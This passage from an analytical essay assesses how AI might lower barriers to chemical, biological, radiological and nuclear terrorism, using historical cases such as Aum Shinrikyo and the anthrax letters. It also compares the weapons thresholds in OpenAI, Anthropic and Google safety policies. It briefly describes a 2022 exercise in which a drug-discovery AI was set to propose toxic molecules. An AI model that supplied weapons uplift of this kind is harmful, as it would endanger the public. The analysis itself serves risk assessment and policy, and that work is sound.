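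The precise figures deserve little confidence, and Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to structure thinking rather than a forecast. Once enabling technologies are clearly ahead of detection, the model gives detectors a fixed 10 per cent chance of catching an attempt. The basic results are therefore close to 0.05 attempts a year, times 0.9, times the number of years that detection is behind. In the transformative scenario, detection falls behind after about one year, and the remaining nine years give roughly 0.40. The results mostly reflect an assumption about when enabling technologies overtake detection. The enabling index also combines AI with other technologies, so it can't show how much of the increase comes from AI.

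Political choice is another limit. Allison and Herzog count roughly ten technologically advanced NPT members that know the whole process of making nuclear fuel and have not built weapons, so a lack of knowledge is plainly not what stops them. AI would matter more to a government that wants the bomb but lacks the people to build it, and testing whether a chatbot helps a novice would reveal little about how much it would help such a government.

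### Radiological material and a different kind of harm

Hospitals and industry use radioactive sources for work such as treating cancer and inspecting equipment, so society can't lock them all away as it tries to do with weapons-grade uranium. The National Academies judge that the technical barriers to a radiological weapon are much lower than those to a nuclear weapon, and that the material is more available. They conclude that terrorists are more likely to use a radiological weapon.

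The record so far doesn't fit that conclusion well. If lack of access were the only obstacle, radiological attacks should be fairly common, yet POICN's successor lists about ten attacks or attempts in 35 years and none since 2009. Thousands of incidents of material outside regulatory control have led to very few known attacks. Many of those incidents involved no malicious intent, and most known traffickers wanted money. Groups that want to kill may also see little reason to choose a weapon less deadly than ordinary explosives. Attacks may often have been limited by a lack of motive, which tests of an AI model don't measure.

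A radiological attack would be expected to kill far fewer people than a nuclear explosion. The National Academies say that some loss of life is possible, but expect much of the damage to come from fear, evacuation and a long, expensive clean-up that might close several city blocks. Anxiety could depress the local economy even after the clean-up ended. In 1995 Chechen rebels left a package of radioactive material in Moscow and told television reporters where it was. The device did not go off, but it showed that the rebels could threaten the city.

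A 1987 accident in the Brazilian city of Goiânia gives a better idea of the toll of radioactive contamination than any attack has. It killed four people, comparable to a bad road accident, and contaminated about 250. More than 100,000 people, several hundred times the number contaminated, came forward or were sent for screening. Workers demolished several homes, and buyers elsewhere in Brazil avoided goods from the region.

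This makes radiological weapons hard to fit under a threshold based on mass casualties. Ackerman and Jacome's definition of a weapon of mass destruction also includes widespread social disruption and devastating economic loss, and a radiological attack could conceivably meet it without killing many people. Including radiological weapons in CBRN doesn't settle which of these harms a company should count. A company that counts only deaths may dismiss the domain, while one that counts disruption has to decide how much disruption is as bad as a death.

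### What an AI model could change

No language model can supply fissile material, so a model's high score on nuclear questions is poor evidence of danger from a non-state group that has none. The Frontier Model Forum adds that it is hard to identify nuclear knowledge that would be harmful in isolation from threats to nuclear facilities. Much of the relevant information is also classified, which is one reason governments have helped test models' nuclear knowledge.

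AI could still affect the barrier indirectly. The experts at the Forum's workshops worried that it might help malicious actors make sense of scattered public information about protected sites, plan more effectively or deceive staff, though they regarded these as theoretical possibilities that need more research. They also pointed out that the same abilities would threaten other critical infrastructure, so a company might learn more about this nuclear risk from its cybersecurity and manipulation tests than from its nuclear ones. The Forum suggests concentrating on testing and strengthening the protection of nuclear sites rather than on AI capabilities. That is sensible, but a company can't check for itself whether security at those sites is keeping up with its models' abilities.

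Allison and Herzog describe how defenders can also use AI to search satellite images, flag suspicious trade and analyse inspection data. But they worry that agencies may take years to adopt promising tools because of validation rules, commercial secrecy and governments' concerns about sovereignty, while anyone can adopt a commercial model immediately.

Access to material limits radiological weapons less than nuclear ones, so AI advice could matter more. But an attacker also needs less technical knowledge, which may leave less for a model to add. Historical incidents can't show which effect is larger, and researchers have since tested radiological planning directly in a controlled study.

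AI might also make a radiological attack worse after it has happened. Because much of the harm comes from fear, the National Academies worry about false information, which AI could make more convincing and more damaging. Emergency managers fear that people might then ignore safety instructions. A model could contribute to that harm without helping with the weapon, so a test of weapons knowledge would not detect it.

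## The historical record on chemical and biological weapons

The POICN database contains far more chemical and biological events than radiological and nuclear ones, so there is more historical evidence about the obstacles to chemical and biological weapons. Neither requires anything as scarce as fissile material. Governments can restrict many of the chemicals an attacker would want, but they have much less control over biological material, and the main obstacle to biological weapons has usually been a lack of skill.

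### How the chemical treaty controls precursors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons outright. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks that the 193 member states comply. The ban covers any chemical intended for use as a weapon, even if the treaty doesn't list it, according to WFUNA's guide for student delegates, the *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025).

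Inspectors can't watch every chemical, so the treaty concentrates on three lists, called schedules, which cover toxic chemicals and their precursors (the chemicals used to make them). The British Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) describes how Britain applies them. Schedule 1 includes nerve and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses. Anyone who wants to make, hold or use Schedule 1 chemicals needs a licence, and the whole country may have no more than one tonne of them in total. The rules for Schedules 2 and 3 are looser, and industry often makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities.

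Companies and universities report their work with listed chemicals to the government, which passes the information to the OPCW. Inspectors visit some of the declared sites. The British authority deals with about 350 organisations a year. Eleven received Schedule 1 licences in 2025. Inspectors made five visits that year, three of them to plants that make organic chemicals outside the schedules.

The same lists determine which imports and exports states must control. A supplier or customs officer can therefore stop a sale of precursors, and a suspicious order can alert the authorities to a plot. The OPCW monitors trade in listed chemicals, and its *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026) credits this work with reducing the risk that precursors are diverted. The organisation is also drafting "Know Your Customer" guidelines, mainly for smaller firms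 and countries with few resources.

These controls are only as effective as the national laws that implement them. The OPCW (2026) reported in March that 131 member states had passed all the basic legislation the treaty requires. Another 36 had passed some of it, and the remaining 26 had either passed none or sent no information.

Inspections also depend heavily on honest declarations, as they did in Iraq's nuclear case. Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was inaccurate and incomplete, and OPCW staff spent more than 11 years trying to resolve the gaps. In January 2026, after a change of government, they went to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that might have counted as chemical weapons. Syrian officials told them the cylinders were gone, reportedly taken to a scrapyard to be destroyed. The OPCW sees an acute risk that Syrian weapons or materials will leak to non-state groups. A group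 that obtained a finished weapon this way would need much less of the knowledge an AI model could offer.

### Why common industrial chemicals weaken the barrier

Many toxic chemicals are too widely used for ordinary purposes to be restricted as tightly as nerve agents. Water treatment, for example, relies on chlorine. The treaty bans the use of such chemicals as weapons but doesn't stop people from obtaining them.

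Writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal of the US Military Academy's counterterrorism centre, the terrorism analyst Peter Bergen reviewed how groups have used these chemicals. Al-Qaeda in Iraq set off a series of chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007. Charles Faddis, who led the CIA's operations against the network, recalled that people were killed by the explosions rather than the chlorine. The group's successor, Islamic State, used chlorine dozens of times against Iraqi and Kurdish forces. It also made mustard agent, a Schedule 1 chemical, but of poorer quality than that used in the First World War.

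Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and at one point could tax a population larger than New York City's. Bergen concludes from its poor results that the barriers to an effective weapon were very high. That is probably right, but the group was also fighting a war. Faddis described a large effort to secure the chlorine and to kill or capture the bomb-makers, so the poor results were partly due to the work of soldiers and intelligence officers, not only to the difficulty of the chemistry.

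The chemical domain therefore has at least two different bottlenecks. An attacker who wants to make a nerve agent needs controlled precursors and considerable skill. Common industrial chemicals are easy to find, but it is hard to cause more harm with them than with a conventional bomb. Testing whether a model can explain how to make a nerve agent wouldn't reveal much about the second bottleneck.

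Even the border between chemical and biological weapons is unclear. Both the chemical and the biological weapons treaties cover toxins such as ricin, which comes from a plant. In the three ricin plots since 2001 that Bergen describes, nobody managed to use the poison.

### Aum Shinrikyo's two programmes

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo subway attack, is the best test of what a well-funded private group could do. It had tens of thousands of followers and hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, recruited talented scientists, and pursued both chemical and biological weapons for several years.

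The chemical programme produced the nerve agent sarin, which the cult used in Matsumoto in 1994 and in Tokyo in 1995. The attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). The Tokyo attack, which accounted for 13 of the deaths, is one of the worst chemical attacks by a non-state group, but its toll was far below what the phrase "weapon of mass destruction" suggests.

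The cult's biological attacks failed. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls the programme the most extensive non-state biological effort discovered so far, and notes that repeated failure did not discourage the cult. Aum had money, motive, equipment and trained people for both chemical and biological weapons, but completed all four steps described earlier only for chemical weapons.

The most detailed explanation comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) study based on interviews and correspondence with the cult's former leaders. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the project, thought chemical weapons were more accessible to terrorists than biological ones. He told CNAS that a properly trained chemist can "follow the recipe", whereas growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". The cult's chief biologist had trained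 in a different branch of biology from the one the work required.

The same leaders, finances and police force were involved in both efforts, so differences in these can't explain why the results differed. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of working with chemical rather than biological weapons. The cult may have recruited better chemists than biologists, and a group with better biologists than chemists might have had the opposite results. The study also relies on former members' memories and candor many years later.

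Aum Shinrikyo could buy what it needed for its chemical programme on the open market, and it attacked Tokyo two years before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. Today's controls might have stopped the programme or at least exposed it. Aum's history is therefore better evidence that trained chemists could make a nerve agent than that a similar group could now get the materials.

Organisational problems held back both programmes. Senior members exaggerated the progress of their own projects to please the cult's leader. Japanese police were "remarkably lax", according to the study, but their occasional actions still frightened the cult into shelving its weapons work several times. Danzig regarded this paranoia as an important disruption in itself.

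Bergen stresses how little Aum achieved with so much money and scientific talent. Danzig's team was struck by the group's persistence, and Fox News reported the team's view that even a seemingly marginal group can succeed with persistence and luck. These lessons are compatible, because each attempt may have had a low chance of success, but a group with years to spare could make many attempts.

This suggests a kind of uplift that a single test would miss. If a model helped people learn from failure faster, they could make more attempts before the police arrived, even if all of the model's answers were available elsewhere. Bad advice from a model could also waste months of their time.

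### What AI could change in chemistry

A scientific advisory group at the OPCW expects hands-on skill in chemistry to become less valuable. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the group warns that AI tools could reduce the time and expertise needed to design toxic chemicals. It is especially interested in the combination of AI with automated laboratories, which could reduce "dependence on tacit human expertise" and change the traditional signs of weapons work. Such laboratories are still most common in advanced research, so for now this is a forecast about a spreading technology and does not describe what terrorists can do.

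Designing a chemical is only an early step toward producing it. In a 2022 exercise, researchers at a drug-discovery company set their AI system to look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones, and it proposed thousands within hours. Bergen quotes the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin, who replied that a list of chemicals doesn't show that anyone could make them or that they would be stable and effective. Drug companies start with millions of candidates and find very few worth producing.

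The exercise does matter for the schedules, because a list can include only chemicals that its drafters have thought of. The purpose-based ban covers a new poison automatically, but customs officers and suppliers work from lists.

### Why skill matters more in biology

Disease-causing organisms occur in nature and reproduce, so governments can't guard a limited stock of them as they do with uranium. States do restrict dangerous samples and equipment, but the Biological Weapons Convention, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, has no inspectors to verify compliance. According to a George Mason University (2024) summary of research by its biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, acquiring the necessary knowledge is the more significant barrier to biological weapons.

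Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied the weapons programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and Aum. She interviewed former participants and spent two years doing fieldwork in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union ran part of its programme. Her book, *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015), concludes that developing bioweapons is difficult, slow and expensive, and rarely achieves what its sponsors expect.

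One Soviet case shows why Ben Ouagrham-Gormley puts so much weight on tacit knowledge. An institute in Russia designed a weapon and sent samples and extensive written instructions to a plant in Kazakhstan. The plant's staff were trained professionals with state support, but they couldn't reproduce the weapon until scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Her *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* reports that the plant needed five years in all, much of it spent adapting the work to local conditions, and that the result still differed from the original.

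She argues that such knowledge is held in several places. Some of it belongs to individuals, who may not know what they are doing right. Some belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up, because no member has all of it. An organisation's habits also matter, including whether junior staff can admit that something has gone wrong. On this account, hiring one brilliant scientist is not enough to create a programme.

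Poor management could undo technical strengths. In *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a scholarly discussion of the book, Eden describes how rigid planning and secrecy led Soviet staff to follow "correct" procedures and even to fake results. The American programme suffered from divided management, repeated reorganisation and low priority. Egert adds that Aum lost know-how when it moved its work out of Tokyo because of security worries.

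Secrecy is a particular problem for illegal programmes. Scientists normally learn by talking to colleagues, visiting other laboratories and publishing, all of which covert groups have to limit. An earlier article, *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012), found that such intangible factors constrained South Africa and Aum in the same way as the much larger programmes.

Kathleen Vogel, who often worked with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, came to related conclusions in her 2013 book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*. As Egert explains in the roundtable, Vogel criticised analysts for using a "technological frame", in which they count equipment and materials but ignore the social setting in which people learn to use them. American assessments of Iraq before the 2003 invasion were wrong partly because analysts inferred weapons from signs of capability.

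This history is an imperfect guide to what terrorists could do. The Soviet Union eventually produced very large stocks despite its inefficiencies, so a lack of skill delayed a determined state but did not stop it. States also wanted dependable weapons in military quantities. A small group might settle for something crude, and some of the steps that took the Soviet plant years could matter less to it. Aum's failure suggests even modest aims were hard to meet, but it is only one case.

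### What the anthrax letters suggest about insiders

In October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and members of Congress. Five people died. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US government researcher with access to secure laboratories, had acted alone. Ivins died in 2008, so no court tested that finding.

If the FBI was right, one person killed people with a biological agent, which Aum's entire biological programme had failed to do. That person already had the training and access that the cult lacked, which fits the view that expertise is the main obstacle. The case also weakens the claim that a biological attack always takes a team, although five deaths are far fewer than a mass-casualty attack would cause. Bergen points out that an untrained gunman killed about ten times as many people at a Florida nightclub in 2016.

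Leading specialists need little help from a model in their own subject. Staff vetting and laboratory security are the most important controls on them, and a threshold based on help to novices doesn't address either.

The more uncertain group is people between novices and specialists. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) uses Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's term "sub-experts" for people with advanced theoretical training but no practical experience of weapons work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that experts in adjacent fields could use AI to bridge the gaps between disciplines. Aum's chief biologist had such a gap, and an AI model might have helped him more than it would have helped a follower with no scientific training. This is a reason to include both kinds of user in tests.

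Past attackers have often been educated, but seldom in biology, so many would count as novices in that field despite having degrees. Bergen and a colleague examined 79 people behind five major jihadist attacks and found that more than half had attended university. More than half of that group had studied scientific or technical subjects, most often engineering.

### Brent and McKelvey's challenge

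In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that analysts have greatly overestimated the importance of tacit knowledge. They fear that safety assessments based on this view create a false sense of security.

They first look at past technical projects, including one by a lone extremist, to show that people can succeed at demanding work without the long apprenticeship that the tacit-knowledge view seems to require. From these cases they draw a list of "elements of success", which a language model can put into words. They then question three models from 2024 and judge that the models already give accurate guidance on a demanding biological task. If the knowledge that matters can be written down, a model can pass it on, and a novice's lack of laboratory experience offers little protection.

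Brent and McKelvey also criticise the benchmarks that companies use to measure danger. In the abstract of their paper, first released in June 2025, they identify two faults: a mistaken belief that weapons work requires skills people can't easily put into words, and tests that overlook some of the ways AI can help. They would base new tests on the elements of success, though they suspect that better tests alone won't prevent a catastrophe.

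Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects to how this type of argument defines tacit knowledge, though she doesn't name Brent and McKelvey. She thinks analysts have reduced it to laboratory tips that anyone could write down, and have then shown that AI can supply the tips. Some tacit knowledge does consist of such tips, but correct instructions don't confer unconscious skill or the shared knowledge of a team.

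She also doubts that novices could use AI advice safely even when most of it is right, because they can't recognise a critical error in the instructions or judge whether a suggested remedy makes sense. Experts can, but they still have to check the advice in the laboratory. She sees AI as the latest in a series of technologies since the 1980s that commentators expected to make expertise unnecessary.

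A supporter of Brent and McKelvey could reasonably reply that a model offers help that the Soviet plant's documents couldn't. A user can describe what went wrong and get a suggested cause and revised advice, which is closer to what the visiting scientists provided. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that models can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge and tailored help in real time through video and audio. Models have also improved a great deal since 2024, so Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about errors is probably weaker now, but her point about physical skill doesn't depend on how accurate the advice is.

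Neither side's evidence settles the question. Brent and McKelvey show that models can produce guidance that knowledgeable readers judge accurate, but a conversation doesn't show that a novice could carry it out. Their case of the lone extremist involved explosives, and if Danzig is right that trained chemists can follow a recipe more easily than biologists can, success in chemistry is weak evidence about biology. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley shows that written instructions failed in the past, but none of the programmes she studied had an adviser available at any hour.

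Company tests can have the same problem of definition. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. The answers are obscure to outsiders or known only to people who have tried the work. Every model OpenAI tested beat a strong individual expert's score of 63 per cent, but none beat the 80 per cent that experts reached by consensus. A multiple-choice question can test only knowledge that someone has put into words, so the test can't measure the kind of knowledge that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers most important.

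In August 2026, Stanford scientists announced that they had used AI to design 16 new viruses and then made them. The viruses attack bacteria and are not human pathogens. Skilled researchers did the physical work in a well-equipped laboratory, so the result shows that AI can help experts create something new, but not how far it can help someone without their training.

If Brent and McKelvey are right, a company might release a dangerous model because it assumes novices would fail. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, governments might restrict useful research and spend heavily on the wrong defences, as she believes they did after September 2001. The company's mistake could lead to far more deaths, which is a good argument for precaution while the evidence is uncertain, but it isn't evidence that novices would succeed. Researchers have begun to test that directly in trials that put novices in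 a laboratory.

### Delivery as a separate obstacle

An attacker who has a toxic chemical or a dangerous organism still has to expose people to enough of it to do harm. This takes different expertise from making the agent, and the result depends partly on conditions the attacker can't control. It is also hard to practise, because a realistic rehearsal could injure the attackers or expose the plot.

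Ben Ouagrham-Gormley complains that most assessments of new technology stop at the first stage, the creation of an agent. In her account, each later stage needs its own skills and adds new ways for the effort to fail. Both superpowers had agents that failed at intermediate stages. She recommends that analysts ask which stage a new tool affects, whether the benefit extends beyond that stage and what new difficulties it introduces.

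The history of chemical attacks supports treating delivery separately from obtaining the chemical. Al-Qaeda in Iraq and Aum Shinrikyo both had a toxic chemical and used it, but their attacks killed far fewer people than is commonly imagined for such an attack.

A company that tests only whether a model can explain how to make a chemical or biological agent may overstate the danger if delivery remains hard, or understate it if the model is good at later, untested steps.

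Defenders can also intervene at the delivery stage by protecting likely targets, detecting an attack early and treating the victims. These measures work whether or not the attackers had help from AI.

### Contagion and biology's worst case

Unlike chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, a contagious disease can harm far more people than the attack directly exposes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that an engineered pathogen could spread around the world.

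Suppose an attack infects ten people. If the disease doesn't spread, the total remains ten. If each case causes an average of 0.5 more, the total approaches 20, and if each causes an average of 0.9 more, it approaches 100. If the average is above one, the outbreak keeps growing until immunity, medicine or changes in behaviour slow it down. A small difference in how easily the disease spreads can therefore matter more than a large difference in the size of the original attack.

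Most biological agents in the historical record don't work this way. Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, so the 2001 letters are little evidence of how dangerous a deliberate epidemic would be. Giving "biological" a single level of risk groups attacks that might kill a handful of people with a pandemic that might kill millions. Righetti's estimates, described earlier, cover only epidemics and imply an average of more than a million deaths for each one.

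Contagion may also deter some attackers, because a group with a territory or a population to protect can't be sure that an epidemic will spare its own side. This would matter less to an apocalyptic cult such as Aum, so a reassuring record among insurgents with political aims doesn't show that every group would hold back.

None of the attacks described here started an epidemic, but as with nuclear attacks, that doesn't prove the chance is negligible. If the chance were 1 per cent a year, there would still be about a 70 per cent chance of seeing no epidemic in 35 years. Yet a risk that small could account for most of the expected deaths from CBRN terrorism. The low death tolls of past biological attacks are therefore a poor guide, for a company setting thresholds, to how much a small increase in capability might matter.

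## How company rules and laws divide the four domains

AI companies set out their capability thresholds in frontier safety policies, which describe the abilities they consider dangerous and what they will do if a model has them. METR, which evaluates AI models, proposed such policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have one.

A company that names a domain in its policy usually makes promises about it. OpenAI, for example, promises not to release a model that crosses its biological and chemical threshold until the safeguards are good enough. A company without a nuclear threshold can still test for nuclear abilities and block nuclear requests, but it hasn't said in advance what test result would make it act.

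OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) are voluntary. Each company also has a document describing how it meets its legal duties: OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) and Anthropic's *Frontier Compliance Framework*. Google has a single document, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and Amazon also has a policy. The two most relevant legal texts are California's SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

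| Text | How it groups the domains | Nuclear and radiological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first Preparedness Framework (2023) | One CBRN category | Included |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical together | Under research, with no threshold |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | One CBRN category | Named, but absent from the risk tiers |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025) | One CBRN category | Included |
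| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) | Chemical and biological together | Absent from the thresholds |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | All four domains | Included |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | One CBRN category | Included |
| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework (February 2025) | One CBRN category | Included |
| California, SB 53 (2025) | One CBRN category | Included |
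| European Union, Code of Practice (2025) | One CBRN category | Included |

Every text in the table puts chemical and biological weapons in the same category. The separate likelihood thresholds described earlier for each domain come from a research proposal, not from a company or a law.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tracked CBRN as one category in 2023. Since April 2025 it has tracked biological and chemical capabilities together and has listed nuclear and radiological capabilities as a "research category", which it studies without setting a threshold. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

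- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could include thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- Net new: the same attacker could not achieve the result, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it from following.

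OpenAI says that some research categories need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously, and that others cause no direct harm but could weaken its safeguards. Nuclear and radiological weapons do cause direct harm, so they are presumably research categories at least partly because their risks can't yet be measured rigorously.

In May 2026 OpenAI gave more detail, arguing that making a working nuclear weapon takes a great deal of expertise and classified information, as well as fissile material and specialised equipment, and that studying the subject fully requires a classified setting. This explanation is reasonable for nuclear weapons, but OpenAI also applied it to radiological weapons, which need no fissile material and much less expertise.

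The historical record suggests that nuclear and radiological weapons fail different criteria. The ratings below are inferences from that record, not OpenAI's own.

| Criterion | Nuclear | Radiological |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Doubtful for a group without fissile material, stronger for a state | Yes |
| Measurable | Only partly, because much of the information is classified | Probably |
| Severe | Yes | Doubtful, because few deaths are likely |
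| Net new | Yes, if AI made a terrorist bomb possible | Doubtful, because the technical barriers were already low |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Probably, although clean-up is possible |

If nuclear capabilities are on the research list mainly because OpenAI can't measure them, their place there is weak evidence of how dangerous they are. OpenAI could fairly reply that a company working alone can't use a threshold without a test to show when a model has reached it. But governments can run classified tests, and OpenAI says it would strengthen safeguards in this area in consultation with the US government.

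The research entry fits the nuclear bottlenecks better than most CBRN thresholds do. It covers a model that could speed up "development of or access to a nuclear threat while remaining undetected". Lack of access to material stops terrorist groups, and avoiding detection is a central problem for a secret state programme.

OpenAI has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningfully more help than the tools of 2021 did, enabling them to create known threats. It reaches "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, when connected to equipment, it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. At High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before release. At Critical, it would halt further development until it had worked out what safeguards would be sufficient.

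The legal framework of May 2026 restores the CBRN heading but barely changes these thresholds. Its upper two tiers repeat High and Critical almost word for word, and none of its three tiers mentions a nuclear or radiological weapon. OpenAI acknowledges that it mainly builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats, but someone who read only the heading could easily think it had thresholds for all four domains.

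The lowest tier includes models that lower barriers for experts. A model that greatly helped trained scientists with a known weapon but was of little use to novices might therefore stay in that tier. Aum Shinrikyo's chief biologist had trained in the wrong branch of biology, so he was neither a novice nor a relevant expert. It isn't clear which tier would cover a model that helped someone like him.

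### Anthropic's change from CBRN to chemical and biological

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* described a single CBRN threshold in October 2024. The company added a second in March 2025. The wording then changed twice more across the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 3.0 (2026) and the current version.

| Version | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
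| 2.2 (May 2025) | CBRN-3: significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and deploy, CBRN weapons | CBRN-4: substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop CBRN weapons |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Significantly help such people make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 |
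| 3.3 and 3.4 (May and July 2026) | Unchanged | Substitute for the scarce expertise that is the main barrier to new chemical or biological weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Anthropic calls the newer pair CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 is for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones.

The older thresholds covered four domains in name but already leaned towards biology. CBRN-4 concerned state programmes, where nuclear help might matter most because a state can produce its own fissile material. But in practice Anthropic defined the threshold as helping a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists approach the level of a world-class state bioweapons programme. And when Anthropic explained in May 2025 why it had introduced stronger protections, it cited an earlier model's progress on biological tasks as a sign that CBRN-3 was getting close.

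CBRN-3 also had two wordings. The summary in version 2.2 required help to "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon, while the appendix referred to "obtaining, producing, or deploying" one. The first wording suggests the model must help with the whole route to an attack, whereas the second could cover help with just one step. The difference matters greatly for nuclear weapons, because good technical advice might satisfy the second wording even if the people receiving it could not get fissile material.

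A similar ambiguity remains in CB-1. The policy still refers to making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it, but in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic summarises CB-1 as meaningful help for someone with a basic technical background to "synthesize a known weapon". Delivery has often been a separate obstacle, so a model could meet the summary's description without fully meeting the policy's. The broader summary is safer if it leads Anthropic to add protections earlier, but it makes Anthropic's judgement harder for outsiders to interpret.

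### The revised threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic rewrote CB-2 in version 3.3. A model now reaches it if a well-resourced team designing and deploying a new weapon could use the model for all the work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic suggests there may be hundreds of such specialists. Its example of a well-resourced team has millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. The baseline for comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

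Anthropic's brief published explanation is that it revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". The new threshold is easier to reach in one respect, because a weapon now has to match COVID-19 rather than far exceed it. It may be harder to reach in another, because "significant" help is no longer enough and the model must replace expertise that very few people have.

Version 3.4 left both chemical and biological thresholds alone. It was still the newest version on Anthropic's list in mid-November 2026.

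The new wording is unusual among company thresholds because it specifies a bottleneck, so evaluators know what to look for. A model that improves many other parts of a project but can't replace the scarce specialist doesn't reach CB-2. But the threshold depends on Anthropic having identified the right bottleneck. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's research suggests that much of the necessary knowledge belongs to teams and organisations, so replacing one specialist might not be enough for a programme to succeed. A team that already had a specialist might also benefit greatly from a model that made everyone else faster, which could raise the risk without bringing the model closer to CB-2.

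Anthropic also makes fewer firm promises for CB-2 than its severity might suggest. It commits to protections that are at least as strong as those for CB-1 and cover more uses of the model, and to advising policymakers on how to detect and respond to the most likely threats. It recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, under which developers should make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to get around the safeguards or steal the model. Anthropic says it can't promise to meet such standards regardless of what competitors do.

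### Why Anthropic dropped nuclear and radiological weapons

Neither version 3.0 nor version 3.4 gives a reason for removing nuclear and radiological weapons. Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, noticed the omission soon after the rewrite. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, they guessed that Anthropic might now consider these risks unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

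Anthropic's documents offer some support for this guess. When it announced the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said that its existing protections against misuse were "primarily about risks from chemical and biological weapons". The policy says it concentrates on the catastrophic risks that Anthropic prioritises most, and gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples of catastrophe. A dirty bomb would fall far short of that scale. A nuclear explosion in a city might approach it, but is unlikely because fissile material is hard to get.

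There is a good case for removing the nuclear threshold. A threshold based on knowledge could lead a company to impose restrictions when its model had learned some physics but could not help any realistic attacker. Removing it also lets the company spend more effort on biology, where skill matters more and the worst outcome is a pandemic.

Without an explanation, outsiders can't tell what, if anything, would make Anthropic restore the threshold. If it is relying on governments to guard fissile material, it should reconsider when that protection weakens. If it is relying on classified government tests, it should reconsider if those tests stop. And if it thinks its models add little to existing knowledge, a much better model could change its conclusion.

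The policy mentions weapons development in one other place, its threshold for automated research. This threshold covers AI that could dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields that affect international security, such as energy, weapons development and AI. In principle this could include a state's nuclear research, but Anthropic currently assesses only whether its models can accelerate AI research.

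Anthropic still covers the two domains in its legal compliance framework, which describes how it assesses and reduces chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Its list for legal compliance is therefore broader than the list for its own priorities. This division could be useful if Anthropic explained it, but without an explanation, people who read only one of the documents may misunderstand what the company covers.

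### Google's reference scenarios

Google covers all four domains with one critical capability level. A model reaches this level if, compared with a world without generative AI, it gives attackers with low to medium resources "uplift in reference scenarios resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". Google told Axios in July that it had not reached this level (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026).

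In April 2026 Google added a "tracked" level, below its critical level, for a material risk of CBRN attacks that could do "significant but not severe harm". If a model reaches either level, Google assesses the remaining risk before releasing it to the public. At the critical level Google also prepares a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced severe risk to an acceptable level.

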